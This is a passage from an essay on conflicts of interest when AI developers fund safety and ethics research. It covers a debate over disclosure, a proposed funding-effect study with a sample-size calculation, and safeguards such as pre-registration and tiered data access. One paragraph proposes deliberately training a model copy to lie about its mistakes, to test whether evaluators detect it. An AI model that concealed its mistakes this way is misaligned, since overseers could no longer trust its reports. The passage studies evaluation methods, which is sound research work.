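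This is a good argument for accepting the money, but it does not show that the resulting literature is balanced. If a developer pays for 100 honest studies of problems it can solve and none of problems it can't, readers learn more about the first kind and may wrongly conclude that the second is rare. A researcher who takes a grant for one subject also probably spends less time on another, since lack of time was the biggest obstacle in Bo and colleagues' survey.

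The defence also compares developer funding only with no funding, but the same money could go through a body that chooses the projects independently. The benefits of the research therefore do not justify letting developers choose the projects, unless developers would refuse to pay on any other terms.

### The case that these conflicts are not significant

In an open letter, O'Connor and Callender asked philosophy journals to require disclosure of industry ties. The philosopher Victor Kumar replied that colleagues with AI industry funding do have a conflict of interest, but not a significant one. He argues that the vast majority of work in AI ethics is already negative. He says that journals are more likely to publish articles that criticise AI than articles that praise it, that grants go to people who identify ethical problems, and that academics have personal reasons to dislike a technology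 that disrupts their teaching and threatens their status. In his view, a "few industry-funded enthusiasts" only make the imbalance less severe.

Callender replied that biased work can do damage even when it is a small minority of the research. Most of the funding for research that linked smoking to lung cancer came from public and nonprofit sources, and a handful of scientists had a large influence on climate change denial. Weatherall and colleagues' simulations of propaganda support this, since policymakers could reach the wrong answer even when most scientists had the right one. Kumar answered that professional and social incentives matter more than company money and distort philosophy in the opposite direction.

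Neither of them has counted articles or conclusions. Even if Kumar is right about the overall balance, opposite biases cancel out only if they affect the same questions. A hundred articles criticising surveillance would not correct a generous assessment of a model's safeguards. His argument also applies less well to safety testing, because a philosopher can criticise a developer without its help, but testing an unreleased model requires the developer's help. Kumar supports disclosure but worries that it may lead journals to refuse industry-funded work, which Callender says he and O'Connor are not proposing.

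Kumar's point about incentives matters for measuring a funding effect in AI safety. As in the dispute over white hat bias in nutrition, independent researchers may be the ones who exaggerate, because alarming results attract attention.

### A study that could settle the matter

The most direct test would be to have many teams assess the same models for the same risks, some with money from the developer and others with public money. Running the test once with teams chosen by the funders and once with teams assigned to funders at random would help to separate the effect of selective funding from the effect of the money on the teams' work. Readers would then classify the conclusions by the usual blinded method, with the favourable answer to each question fixed in advance.

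AI researchers could also set up a study where the right answer is known in advance, which nobody could do for passive smoking. They could train one copy of a model to have a fault, such as lying about its mistakes, leave another copy without it, and have developer-funded and independent teams test both. Developer-funded teams would be too lenient if they missed the fault more often than independent teams did, and independent teams would be too harsh if they reported the fault in the copy that didn't have it.

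Suppose 50% of independent assessments are favourable and the funding effect is as large as the one for drug trials, a relative risk of 1.27. Then 63.5% of developer-funded assessments would be favourable. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about this many assessments:

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.635 × 0.365) ÷ (0.635 − 0.5)²

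= 7.84 × 0.482 ÷ 0.0182 ≈ 208

1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% chance of detection. The second bracket measures how much the results would vary by chance, and the last is the difference the study is trying to detect. A slightly more exact formula gives 211, so the study would need about 210 assessments in each group, or 420 in total. If the effect were much larger, with 80% of developer-funded assessments favourable, the study would need fewer than 40 in each group.

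The study would have to be larger if each team made several assessments, because a lenient team is likely to be lenient every time. If each team made four, and results within a team had a correlation of 0.2, the required number would be multiplied by 1 + (3 × 0.2) = 1.6, to about 336 in each group. Running 420 automated assessments at $1,000 each would cost about $420,000, presumably without salaries, while 420 studies with human subjects at $300,000 each would cost $126 million. A first attempt would therefore have to rely on automated tests.

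This design couldn't show whether funding narrows the questions researchers choose to study, because the organisers would choose the questions. To measure that, the organisers could adapt the method Bo and colleagues used for human studies, and ask researchers which risks they would study with unrestricted money and which they actually study. If the two answers differed more among developer-funded researchers, and the difference grew after they took the money, that would be fairly good evidence that funding had narrowed their choices.

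### Which safeguards suit AI

Pre-registration suits AI testing in principle, but it would be harder to enforce than in medicine, because AI developers can announce results on their own websites without going through a journal. Governments, or evaluators who refused to do unregistered work, would have more power over developers than journals do. Bak-Coleman and colleagues warn that a company can look at its data privately before deciding whether to register a study with academics. A useful register would therefore have to include developers' internal tests. It should also record the exact version of each model, since a developer can change its product during a study, as Meta did with Facebook's feed.

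Open data works well for tests of flattery or bias, but not for tests of whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because the questions and answers could be dangerous. Strauss and colleagues propose giving different groups different levels of access to data on how people use AI products. Academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. The same approach could work for tests that are too dangerous to publish, if developers did not choose the auditors.

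An independent grant-maker like the Health Effects Institute would need to control access to AI models as well as money. Otherwise a researcher could win a grant and still need the developer's permission to do the work. Contracts should also protect a team's access after it publishes unwelcome results.

Abdalla and Abdalla think people who study the effects of technology on society should be financially independent of technology companies. A philosopher or sociologist can often manage this, but a team that tests unreleased models needs the developer's cooperation. Callender mentions a compromise at the University of California, where researchers may accept tobacco money but this triggers a special review. Universities could treat money and privileged access from AI developers the same way.
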